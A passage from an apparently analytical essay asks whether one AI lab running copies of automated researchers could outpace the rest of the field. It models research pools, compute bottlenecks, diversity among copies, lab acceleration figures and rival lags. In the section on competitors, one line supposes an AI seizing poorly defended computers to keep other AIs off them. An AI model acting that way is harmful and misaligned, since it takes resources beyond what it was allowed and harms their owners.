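| Lab is sealed off | 2,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Lab reads everything and shares nothing | 2,000 | 100,000 | 1 | 0 | 1.01 |
| Same, but only the lab has copies: 200,000 at ten times human speed | 2,002,000 | 100,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.4 |
| Everyone has copies, and effort follows computing power | 15% of total | 85% of total | 1 | 0 | 1.07 |

Hanson thinks a project like the sealed-off lab must fail. The lab progresses at about a fifth of the outsiders' pace, which is faster than its 2 per cent share of researchers would suggest, because the parallelisation penalty is greater for the larger pool.

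When the lab reads everything, it moves slightly faster than everyone else combined. This is hardly a counterexample to Hanson, because the lab is mostly using other people's discoveries. A single researcher who read everything and published nothing would also be ahead by this measure. Comparing the lab's speed with and without the outsiders is more informative. Without them, it would lose 79 per cent of its speed, so it depends on them almost as heavily as Hanson supposed.

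With exclusive copies, the lab progresses 3.4 times as fast as the outsiders, and losing the outsiders would slow it by only about 2 per cent. The innovation still comes from a large community of researchers, as Hanson requires, but they now work inside the lab. The lab's effort in this case equals the low end of Chan and colleagues' estimate. At their central figure of 20 million researchers, the lab would progress about 8 times as fast as the outsiders, and at 200 million about 21 times.

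A sealed-off lab could match the rest of the field with far fewer copies. It would need about 9,800 working at ten times human speed, if each did work as good as an average researcher's. Ball expects lab workforces to grow to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands, so in this model the lab could catch up fairly early in that growth.

If everyone has copies, the lab progresses only 7 per cent faster than the others, and only because it reads their work and keeps its own work secret. If it stopped reading their work, it would progress at half their pace. Hanson's argument still works, but it now depends on who owns the computers instead of who employs the researchers. To match everyone else without reading their work, the lab would need as much computing power as all of them combined.

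Even so, the lab makes faster progress in absolute terms when everyone has copies than when it alone has them. Suppose its 15 per cent of computing power supports copies equivalent to 2 million researchers, and the other 85 per cent supports the equivalent of 11.3 million. The outsiders then progress at about 6.6 times their pace before automation, and the lab, which can use their results, at about 7.1 times that pace. With exclusive copies, the lab reached only 3.4 times that pace. If outsiders kept publishing, a lab would therefore prefer exclusive copies only if it cared more about getting ahead of the others than about making faster progress.

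Automation can therefore defeat Hanson's argument only if a single lab has exclusive use of it. The contributors need not be outsiders, but proponents of the replacement reply still have to explain why outsiders would not have similar copies of their own. How long a lab could remain the only one with such copies depends on how quickly rivals catch up.

Leaks of the lab's research also reduce its advantage, even if only the lab can use the copies. If outsiders can use a tenth of the lab's work, its advantage in the third case falls from 3.4 to 2.2. If they can use half, it falls to 1.3. A lab gains more from secrecy as its copies become more productive. Before automation, a tenth of the lab's work gave outsiders the equivalent of only 200 extra researchers, but now it gives them the equivalent of about 200,000, twice their own number.

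Changing λ affects the size of the lab's lead or deficit, but it never changes which side is faster:

| Illustrative case | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed off | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| Reads everything, shares nothing | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| Exclusive copies | 1.4 | 3.4 | 21 | 71 |
| Everyone has copies | 1.02 | 1.07 | 1.18 | 1.26 |

If researchers get badly in one another's way, even exclusive copies give the lab only a modest advantage. When λ is 0.1, a thousandfold increase in the lab's effort makes it 40 per cent faster than the rest of the field. When λ is 1 or more, exclusive copies give the lab an overwhelming advantage. But if everyone has copies, the lab's advantage stays small for every value of λ in the table.

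### What the model leaves out

The model treats research as labour alone, but AI researchers also need computing power for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* uses an equation that includes both this computing power and labour, defined as a firm's human staff plus the copies it can run. If experiments were the only constraint, exclusive copies would not help, because the lab would still have only 15 per cent of the world's computing power for AI research. It would progress at half the outsiders' pace if it were sealed off.

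Davidson told Transformer that limited computing power was "the strongest objection" to an explosion driven by software. Copies might design better experiments or learn more from small ones, but Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed. Software alone does not seem able to drive such an explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they do.

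A few tasks that only people can do could also hold the lab back. New Things Under the Sun's *What if we could automate invention?* explains a model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones in which every step of research is essential, so the slowest step determines the pace. In the article's example, machines take over 2.3 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. After a century people do only a tenth of the original tasks, yet technology still advances at the same steady rate, because each advance has to wait for people to finish their tasks.

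If this is true of the lab, and its copies do 90 per cent of the work almost instantly, its 2,000 people can concentrate on the remaining tenth, which makes them as productive as 20,000 people doing everything. That is still a fifth of the outside workforce. A sealed-off lab with 2 per cent as many researchers as everyone else would have to automate 98 per cent of the work to match them. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's count of the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision, which rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. If people had to do all the rest, a staff of 2,000 would do the work of about 2,700.

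The essential-task model may be too strict, since researchers can sometimes replace one kind of work with another, for instance by running fewer experiments and analysing each more thoroughly. But it shows why a lab that has automated most of its research may still be far from replacing the outside world.

A constant λ also implies that adding copies always helps. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible because no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. They have to find improvements, then install them, then test them. He therefore adds a ceiling on how much effort a project can use at once. Better ways of dividing and combining work, such as systems that coordinate teams of AI agents, can raise the ceiling. With a ceiling of 50,000 researchers' worth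 of effort, the lab, if sealed off, would progress at about three-quarters of the outsiders' pace, even with millions of copies.

Trammell expects a large one-time rise in this ceiling when copies replace people. New copies start with the same knowledge, can share code and records without years of training, and presumably would not leave to found a competitor. But at present they are much more alike than people are, so a thousand copies may contribute less than a thousand different researchers. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to see when extra agents stop helping.

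The model also treats one copy working at ten times human speed as equal to ten copies working at human speed. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that they are very different. It argues that extra copies can share routine work such as tuning and scaling experiments, but new insights come one after another, so only faster thinking speeds them up. If the parallelisation penalty applied to the number of copies but not to their speed, a sealed-off lab with exclusive copies would progress about 13 times as fast as outsiders, rather than 3.3 times. However, a researcher who thinks ten times as fast must still wait three months for a three-month training run.

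Treating all the outsiders as one pool favours Hanson's argument, because they include rival companies that keep secrets from one another and repeat one another's work. Their combined pace may therefore be slower than the formula implies. The pools cover only AI research, so a lab that outpaced the outsiders by this measure would not yet have out-innovated the whole economy.

Finally, each case describes a single moment, but copies can improve the software that runs them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares efficiency gains to population growth, because they let a lab run more copies on the same computers. Forethought estimates that, worldwide, efficiency improves about tenfold a year and the computing power available to run models grows 2.5-fold. Together, these rates would turn 8,000 copies into 200,000 in a year. But new ideas become harder to find,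 so the lab speeds up only if its workforce grows fast enough to compensate. Using past estimates of both effects, Chan and colleagues calculate that full automation could make progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half if nothing else slowed it down.

If only one lab had this feedback, its advantage of 3.4 would keep growing. If everyone had it, everyone would accelerate, though Ord warns that self-improvement would also widen the gap between the leader and a rival a few months behind.

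Outsiders can meanwhile learn from the leader. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower that advances through its own research and through knowledge that spreads from the leader. This spread stops if the follower gets in front. The paper distinguishes how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level from how long the leader could stop work and still be ahead. The two durations can be very different. Suppose the lab and the outsiders start level, and the lab then progresses 3.4 times as fast for six months without any leaks. The outsiders are then at the level the lab reached about four months earlier, but if the lab stopped, they would need about 14 months to catch up at their own pace.

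## What internal copies cannot yet supply

The two-pool model counts a copy as equal to any outside researcher who works as fast and as well. But outsiders give a lab more than labour. They have ideas its own staff would not have, know things nobody has written down, test their ideas on computers the lab doesn't own, and judge for themselves which questions are worth pursuing. Copies can replace outsiders only if they also supply these things or the lab can do without these things.

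### Different ideas

Copies of one model have all had the same training, so they tend to think of the same things. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers compared time to a river or, less often, a weaver. The models came from several developers, so a lab may not get a different point of view by training a second model.

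A model can apparently also run out of research ideas quickly, even when it produces good ones. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto (2024) had a model produce 4,000 ideas on a topic in language research, and only about 200 were left after they removed duplicates. Expert reviewers still rated the model's ideas as more novel than ideas from human researchers.

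Models also often make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 of them in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

Shared errors limit how well copies can check one another. Suppose a lab asks *n* copies to estimate how much a new training method will help, and averages their answers. If *r* is the correlation between any two copies' errors, the average is as reliable as one from this many independent judges:

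*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

When the correlation between the copies' errors, *r*, is 0.1, a thousand copies are worth about ten independent judges, and so are a million. A thousand people whose errors had a correlation of 0.01 would be worth 91. But the formula applies to averages. A lab looking for a new idea needs only one copy to find it, so a rare answer can be worth more than all the typical ones.

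Experiments with teams of agents give mixed results. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Yubin Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 180 combinations of models, tasks and team structures. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a team with a coordinator did about 81 per cent better than a single agent. On a planning task where each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) cites two other studies from the same year in which groups of agents often did no better than one agent with good tools. All these teams were small and used models that are now well behind the best, so the results are weak evidence about what a million newer agents could do. They suggest, though, that a lab will gain most from copies on work it can split up.

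The best reply is that a lab can make its copies differ on purpose. It can give them different instructions and reading lists, train some on different data, or keep them on separate projects for months so that each builds up its own experience. Human researchers differ partly because they had different careers, and nothing prevents a lab from giving its copies something similar. Changing the instructions and reading lists probably achieves least, since Jiang and colleagues found similar answers even from models that different companies had trained separately. Nobody has yet published a test of varied training data or long separate projects on the scale that the replacement reply requires.

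Copies can also share what they find much faster than people. A lab can put every result in a common record that all its copies read the same day, while outsiders may wait months for a paper. But fast sharing makes copies more alike. In the philosopher Kevin Zollman's 2007 simulations of scientific communities, groups that shared every result settled on an answer sooner, but groups with fewer links were more often right, because some members kept testing the less popular theory. A lab that wanted both speed and variety would have to keep some copies from seeing the others' results for a while.

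Outsiders may be losing some of their variety. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Scientists who were exploring new directions often asked it to propose what they should investigate. If people everywhere take suggestions from the same few models, the lab's copies have less variety to match. However, scientists who were developing a specific direction usually supplied their own question, so they still largely choose what to study.

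### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

A lab could train on every published paper and still miss much of what outsiders know. The economist Friedrich Hayek made this point about whole economies in his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. He argued, against socialists who favoured central planning, that a planning board could never have the information it needed to set prices and production targets, because most of it is what particular people know about their own circumstances, such as which lorries are about to travel half empty. People often can't put this knowledge into words, and it may be out of date by the time it reaches the centre. Hayek concluded that the people who have the knowledge should make the decisions.

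Hayek's argument supports Hanson's by giving a reason why many contributors might be hard to replace, even with an equal number of very clever workers in one place. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig conclude that Hayek's argument becomes much weaker when AI can do all the mental work that people do, and they use a model of ownership to explain why.

Their model can describe a chain of cafés. Either the headquarters owns the cafés or each manager owns one. Joint control allows coordination, which multiplies the value of extra effort by *m*. A manager who owns a café can get a share *s* of the uncoordinated value without any help from the headquarters, and this gives the manager a reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes. If that knowledge can't leave the manager's head, the managers should own the cafés, which is Hayek's conclusion. If it can, the outcome depends on how many cafés the headquarters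 can keep track of. With *N* similar cafés, of which it can follow *K*, central ownership is certain to be better when

*m* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *s*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

With 100 cafés and *s* equal to one half, a headquarters that can follow ten cafés meets this condition only if coordination makes effort about 15 times as valuable. If it can follow all 100, about 1.5 times is enough.

AI raises *K*, because a model can read far more than a manager at headquarters could. It also makes knowledge easier to transfer. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that AI makes old records searchable, learns skills by observing experts, and finds patterns that no person knew about. Walmart's headquarters already gets more information from its tills than a local shopkeeper could once have provided.

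Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list exceptions. Models do badly on rare cases that have left few records, and people are still better at some things that depend on touch or on reading a face. Laws may keep certain decisions local. Local decisions may also work better in times of turbulence, innovation or uncertainty. This last exception matters a great deal here because a project trying to out-innovate everyone else would create those conditions.

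The model also assumes that everyone agrees on the arrangement that produces the most total value. A café manager will pass on local knowledge for a share of the profits, but a rival lab has no reason to hand over its list of failed experiments. AI makes knowledge easier to transfer when its owner is willing to share it, but few owners may be willing to share with a lab that is trying to overtake everyone.

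Hayek's argument is probably weakest for AI research. Much of the field's unwritten knowledge is about how training runs go wrong, and a lab's own runs leave detailed logs that copies of its AI can read. The lab can also learn from users where its released models fail.

Labs may still depend on outsiders' knowledge most for their training data. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, suggests that most of what people call algorithmic progress might come from better training data. If the data improves because labs filter text or create exercises whose answers a computer can check, copies could replace outsiders. They would be less able to do so if the improvement comes from the doctors, lawyers and programmers whom labs pay to write down how they work.

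### Experiments

Each copy needs computing power to think, so copies compete with the lab's experiments for the same chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers need computing power to find out which of their ideas work, and that computing power is useless without researchers who have something worth running.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, although some of his figures seem to make chips less important. He wrote that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations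 to train, and outsiders had usually guessed higher.

These statements are compatible, because the computing power that trains a finished model is only part of what a lab uses. The better algorithms come from experiments, most of which never lead to a product. If training a model takes less computing power than people thought, a lab can also run more realistic experiments. For example, a lab with enough computing power for 10^27 operations of research a year could run ten full-size tests of a model that takes 10^26 operations, or a thousand tests at a hundredth of the size. One reader in the discussion of *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) observed that the figure covers only "most" models, so Anthropic's largest ones may have used more.

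Researchers disagree about how far extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has suggested that the rate of progress is roughly proportional to

labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

Under this formula more labour always helps, though by less each time. Other formulas allow much less substitution. One gives the two inputs the same weights but treats them as hard to exchange for one another, so that with computing power fixed and labour multiplied by *L*, progress speeds up by a factor of 1/(0.55/*L* + 0.45):

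| Labour multiplied by | Speed-up, Greenblatt's formula | Speed-up if inputs are hard to exchange |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 45 | 2.2 |

In the last column, progress never becomes more than 2.2 times as fast, however many copies the lab runs. Whether the replacement reply succeeds depends on which formula is right, because the reply relies on thousandfold increases in labour. But when labour has only tripled, as in the first row, the formulas give almost the same answer. Labs today are probably near that row, so we can't use their recent experience to determine which formula will be right later.

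*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated Anthropic and found no bottlenecks or sharply diminishing returns that would stop progress there from speeding up further. Those who doubt the bottleneck can cite this finding, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks, so readers can't check how METR reached it. Finding no bottlenecks at about twice the old pace is also weak evidence that none would appear at ten times the old pace.

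OpenAI's experience suggests that chips are already scarce. In August 2026 it restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that the allocation of processors to Astra-class models for one kind of training fell by 59 per cent the following week, but researchers working on other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed capacity. They evidently had more experiments waiting than processors to run them on. OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as other obstacles shrink.

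A lab can't copy chips the way it copies software. Epoch AI estimates that the leading labs do not use most of the world's AI computing power, although their share has been growing. Proponents of the replacement reply can answer that a lab doesn't need more experiments if its copies choose better ones.

### Judgement

Researchers call this ability "research taste". It includes knowing which experiment would be most informative and when to give up on an idea. A lab whose copies had twice the taste of its rivals' researchers might learn as much from its chips as the rivals did from twice as many. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling computing power makes progress about 37 per cent faster, which would be useful but would not remove the bottleneck.

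Research taste is hard to test, because a lab's hardest choices concern projects that take months and may never give a clear answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) found that models judge research proposals less well than experts do. The models had to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs on AI safety research. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Human experts would agree an estimated 77 per cent of the time. With little time to reason, the same model scored 48 per cent.

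However, a model scored on its agreement with experts would lose marks whenever it correctly saw something they had missed. Expert opinion of a proposal can also be unreliable, as Si and colleagues found in 2025. They had 43 researchers each spend over 100 hours carrying out ideas from people or from a model. Reviewers had preferred the model's ideas on paper, but once they saw the results, their ratings of those ideas fell much further than their ratings of the human ideas, and most of the model's advantage disappeared. The model was far weaker than today's, but the experiment is a reason to trust a test with real results more than one without them.

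OpenAI researchers who work with the company's agents every day have mixed opinions of them. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that, in interviews, researchers still criticised the agents' judgement and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped to produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra, a few months later. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

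Models' judgement seems to be improving, but a lab's copies may all acquire the same judgement. If they all choose the same mistaken approach, the lab could use all its computing power on it. A field with many independent groups can survive a popular mistake because some of the groups will be trying something else.

### What the labs have measured

Labs now publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October agents completed, without human intervention, 46 per cent of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Performance was uneven across types of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents failed at 75 per cent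 of complex programming tasks for the software that runs finished models. The mix of tasks also changed during the year, so some of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

Research at OpenAI probably speeds up by much less than a factor of two. Suppose a researcher gives an agent ten three-hour tasks, 30 hours of work in all. The agent completes 46 per cent of them, leaving the researcher 16.2 hours of work. Explaining each task and checking the result takes half an hour, which adds five hours. The researcher spends 21.2 hours instead of 30, so the work goes 1.4 times as fast. If tasks like these make up half the job, the whole job goes about 1.17 times as fast. By Greenblatt's formula, with no extra computing power, progress then speeds up by 9 per cent.

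This example could also be too pessimistic. Agents can work at night, do several tasks at once, and run experiments nobody would have had time for. A success rate leaves this out because it measures only how often agents finish the tasks people give them. Converting the share of tasks agents finish into a speed therefore requires knowing how much of the job those tasks make up, what the rest of the job depends on, and what people do with the time they save.

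The same caution applies to the share of Anthropic's research that AI leads, which was 26 per cent in August. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists this share as one of three things for the public to track, along with how well people oversee AI agents and how the company uses its computing power. The measure is more informative than a simple count because it weights tasks by the time they would take people, but Claude supplied some of the ratings.

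Running time is a worse guide, because an agent can run for eight hours and produce nothing useful. In mid-August, OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for each day of human work, which Fortune (2026) misreported as more than three days of "research output". OpenAI's September report also found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and that agents did very little of the high-level planning.

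Code is easy to count, too. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors each added eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked out what it might mean for research. If people used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic model makes each researcher's total output the square root of eight, or about 2.8, times as large. Greenblatt's formula turns this into research that is about 1.8 times as fast:

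| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | Compared with before AI assistance |
|---|---|
| Code per contributor | 8 times |
| Output per researcher, in Kwa's model | 2.8 times |
| Speed of research, with computing power unchanged | 1.8 times |

Kwa found that the middle figure hardly changes if coding is easier or harder to substitute for other work than the model assumes. It depends much more on whether a line of code is still worth as much as it used to be. In an earlier METR trial, developers with AI seemed to write nearly twice as many lines for the same job. Adjusting for that lowers the estimated multiplier on output per researcher to about 2. Kwa's best guess is about 2.5, and some colleagues at METR disagree with the approach.

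Surveys of researchers give higher numbers. In a March poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the Mythos Preview model as without AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would make AI help worth as much as having everyone think, write, code and hold meetings four times as fast. Greenblatt thought that very unlikely. People are also poor judges of their own speed. METR found in 2025 that experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had slowed them down by about as much.

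METR's later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) avoids some of these problems by measuring the models that come out of the research. After eleven weeks of access to the company's staff and internal data, METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast on an index of benchmarks as they had over the previous year and a half (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4.

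METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Tadepalli thinks the share is below half, because a lab whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more computing power for them, and that computing power accounts for some of the acceleration. METR's estimate is the best public evidence that AI speeds up research at a leading lab, but it compares Anthropic with its own past, and a lab would have to speed up more than the rest of the field to out-innovate it.

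A lab may be getting a great deal of help from AI even if its progress stays steady. If each improvement takes twice as much work to find as before, and AI doubles the work the lab can do, progress continues at the old rate. The lab would be moving at about half the speed without AI, yet an index of its models' capability would show no acceleration.

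## Whether the rest of the world gets the same researchers

Other developers may have sped up as much as Anthropic has. That would fit Hanson's fourth premise, that whatever speeds up research inside a project also speeds it up outside. In the two-pool model, who has the copies matters more than any other factor. The lab was 3.4 times as fast as everyone else when it alone had them, but only 7 per cent faster when everyone did.

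### What makes competitors unequal

Hanson asked a general version of the question in a post of 16 November 2008, reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky. He imagined several firms competing to make the next lawnmower or mobile phone and listed fifteen factors that affect how far the best firm will beat the rest. These seven seem the most relevant to AI labs:

| Factor | Effect on the gap | AI labs in 2026 |
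|---|---|---|
| Firms have unequal resources | Widens it | Only a handful can afford frontier research |
| Winning once helps a firm win again | Widens it | Labs use their best models to build the next ones |
| Quality depends on a few crucial choices | Widens it | Two ideas account for most of the progress in algorithms that anyone has traced |
| Firms learn about one another's work | Narrows it | Papers, products and departing staff all carry information |
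| Firms share standards | Narrows it | Most leading models use the Transformer or something close to it |
| Firms need inputs from one another | Narrows it | Google sells computing power to Anthropic, a direct rival |
| Firms own shares in one another | Either, since they share more but mind losing less | Google has also invested in Anthropic |

Hanson thought that big innovations had become less one-sided over time. The form of life we belong to seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, whereas farming and industry left far more room for latecomers. He attributed the change mainly to information leaking more easily. One reader objected that Google's search methods and the most successful hedge funds' trading methods did not seem to leak much. The objection is strong for AI, because a lab could use an automated researcher without showing it to anyone, much as a hedge fund uses its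 trading methods.

Yudkowsky added "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next round of work. He thought recursivity and the advantage of earlier wins explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. Hanson was not sure he understood the idea and did not see why AIs would gain more from earlier wins than a team of people with good tools.

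Yudkowsky also added the question of whether one competitor's use of something stops others from using it. Many people can use the same good design, but an AI that seizes poorly defended computers can keep other AIs off them. An automated researcher needs both a design and chips to run on. The design could spread to everyone, but only one owner can use each chip at a time.

### How an advantage spreads

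Rivals can make the same discovery themselves. In September 2024 OpenAI released its first "reasoning" models, o1-preview and o1-mini, which work through a problem at length before answering, but it kept the training method secret. About four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 and published its method and its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. Knowing that such a model was possible probably helped DeepSeek, because it could spend money on the idea with less fear of failure. In autumn 2026, rival labs also announced some of the same mathematical proofs within days of each other.

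Matching a model on tests is easier than matching it at work, however. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but they think the newer Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks that made Anthropic's products successful. If they are right, Chinese developers took much longer to match useful ability than to match test scores.

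Publication spreads an idea faster than rediscovery, but a lab can stop publishing. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and how the company had trained it. A secret of this kind can last for years. Cryptographers at a British intelligence agency discovered the main ideas of public-key cryptography in the early 1970s and kept them secret, but academics found the same ideas without any leak and published them in 1976 and 1978.

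People who change jobs take their knowledge with them, including what nobody has written down. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, for example. Job changes may spread less knowledge as copies of automated researchers replace people, because the copies do not resign. Bostrom similarly noted in *Superintelligence* that an AI would have no disgruntled employees for competitors to poach or bribe. But a thief who copied an automated researcher's weights would have the whole researcher, while a departing employee takes only part of what a lab knows.

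A lab that sells access to its model also lets rivals use it for their own research. If the product is an automated researcher, customers can pay to use the same researcher as the lab. Labs forbid customers to use the answers to build competing models, but this rule is hard to enforce when the questions look like ordinary programming.

Anyone with enough chips can download an *open-weight* model, run as many copies as the chips allow, and modify it. No lab can withdraw such a model or see what its users do with it. These models can do skilled work. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the updates.

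### How far behind the others are

The leading labs were very close in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of capability, and its scores let us see how soon one company matched another:

| Model | Released in 2026 | Score | An earlier rival that scored at least as high | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.4 | 5 March | 156.1 | Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 weeks |
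| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 156.2 | Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 weeks |
| Meta's Muse Spark | 8 April | 155.1 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | 9 weeks |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 (open-weight) | 20 April | 151.6 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro | 5 months |

The index's margins of error are about ten points wide, too wide to rank the first three reliably. By its central estimates, Google had the best released model in late February and OpenAI had it in March. By June, Anthropic led on a different index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. No company kept the lead for long, as we would expect if Hanson's fourth premise were roughly true of the leading labs.

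Open-weight models are further behind, and the gap may be growing. Epoch AI put the average lag at three months in October 2025 and at four months for January to May 2026. In cyber capabilities, the UK government's AI institute found a lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI's October figure for the same field was six to seven months, and in September it found a lag of about seven months on a test of assembling furniture from photographs. These tests measure different things, so they do not show that the overall lag has nearly doubled, but they do show that a single figure can leave out a lot. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) makes the same point about the indexes people usually quote. The lag that matters here is in the ability to do AI research, and nobody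 publishes a figure for it.

A four-month lag also understates how far behind open models are. Today's best open models match what closed models could do four months ago, but reaching today's frontier may take their developers longer than four months. In Epoch AI's May comparison, open models were eight points behind, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has advanced by about 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that pace eight points take about seven months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) found a similar pattern in June. The open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, matching a closed model only 3.4 months older, but the best closed model by then scored 60.

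### What a leader can keep

All these figures compare released models, so they can miss part of a lab's lead. Suppose the leader releases a model six months after finishing it, and an open-weight developer releases its own one month after finishing it. If the open model comes out four months after the closed one, the developer actually finished it nine months after the leader finished its model. A six-month delay is realistic, since OpenAI spent about that long testing and refining GPT-4 before releasing it.

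Many researchers expect labs to keep their best research systems to themselves. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 people from leading labs, universities and elsewhere, held in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Twenty gave a clear view on whether companies would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Half of these expected companies to keep such models internal, a fifth expected a public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or on government action.

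This was a small and partly self-selected group. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and ten of the 25 participants came through personal contacts or recommendations. Their reasons are more useful than the count. The argument that a release would help competitors came up in twelve interviews, and the argument that serving customers would leave less scarce computing power for research came up in ten. One participant suggested that $100,000 of computing power might do research work that would cost $1,000,000 in salaries. A lab that believed this would have reason to sell access only at a very high price.

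The main counterargument was that labs need revenue and investment, which also came up in ten interviews. A startup founder thought people overestimated the chance of secrecy, since labs have to raise another $20 billion or so every year and must show investors that sales are growing. Others thought governments would step in, or that secrets would leak anyway. One participant expected labs to train a large model, keep it private, and still earn revenue by selling smaller models that had learned from it.

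Computing power is harder to share than software, but it gives a leader only limited protection, because a follower can match an older model with much less of it. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about 6 × 10^24 operations. The model scored slightly higher than xAI's Grok 4, released six and a half months earlier, for which Epoch's very rough estimate is 5 × 10^26. If these estimates are right, Moonshot used about 1% as much computing power as xAI to train its model. Followers can use methods that have improved since the earlier model was trained, and they can skip many of the experiments that failed.

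However, a lab that trains a comparable model also needs chips to run copies of it and their experiments. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for running models seems to be growing much faster than supply. If the leader has ten times as many chips as a follower, it can run ten times as many copies of the same researcher. In the two-pool model, this would make the leader about 2.5 times as fast as that follower.

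### What a six-month lag is worth

Suppose one lab has been six months ahead of its rivals for years. It then gets automated researchers and moves at five times its old pace, and its rivals do the same six months later. During those six months, the leader makes as much progress as it used to make in 30 months, while its rivals make only six months of progress. After that, everyone moves at the same speed and the rivals are still six months behind, but the gap now equals 30 months of progress at the old pace.

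Thirty months of progress at the recent pace is roughly the gap between GPT-4, released in March 2023, and GPT-5, released in August 2025. A lab with that advantage would have much better researchers than its rivals at any given moment, even though the rivals would reach each level half a year after it did.

How the speed-up reaches the rivals makes a large difference. The table shows where the two sides stand one year after the leader speeds up:

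| Who moves five times as fast | Gap in old-pace progress | Lag in calendar time |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone at once, through shared research | 6 months | 1.2 months |
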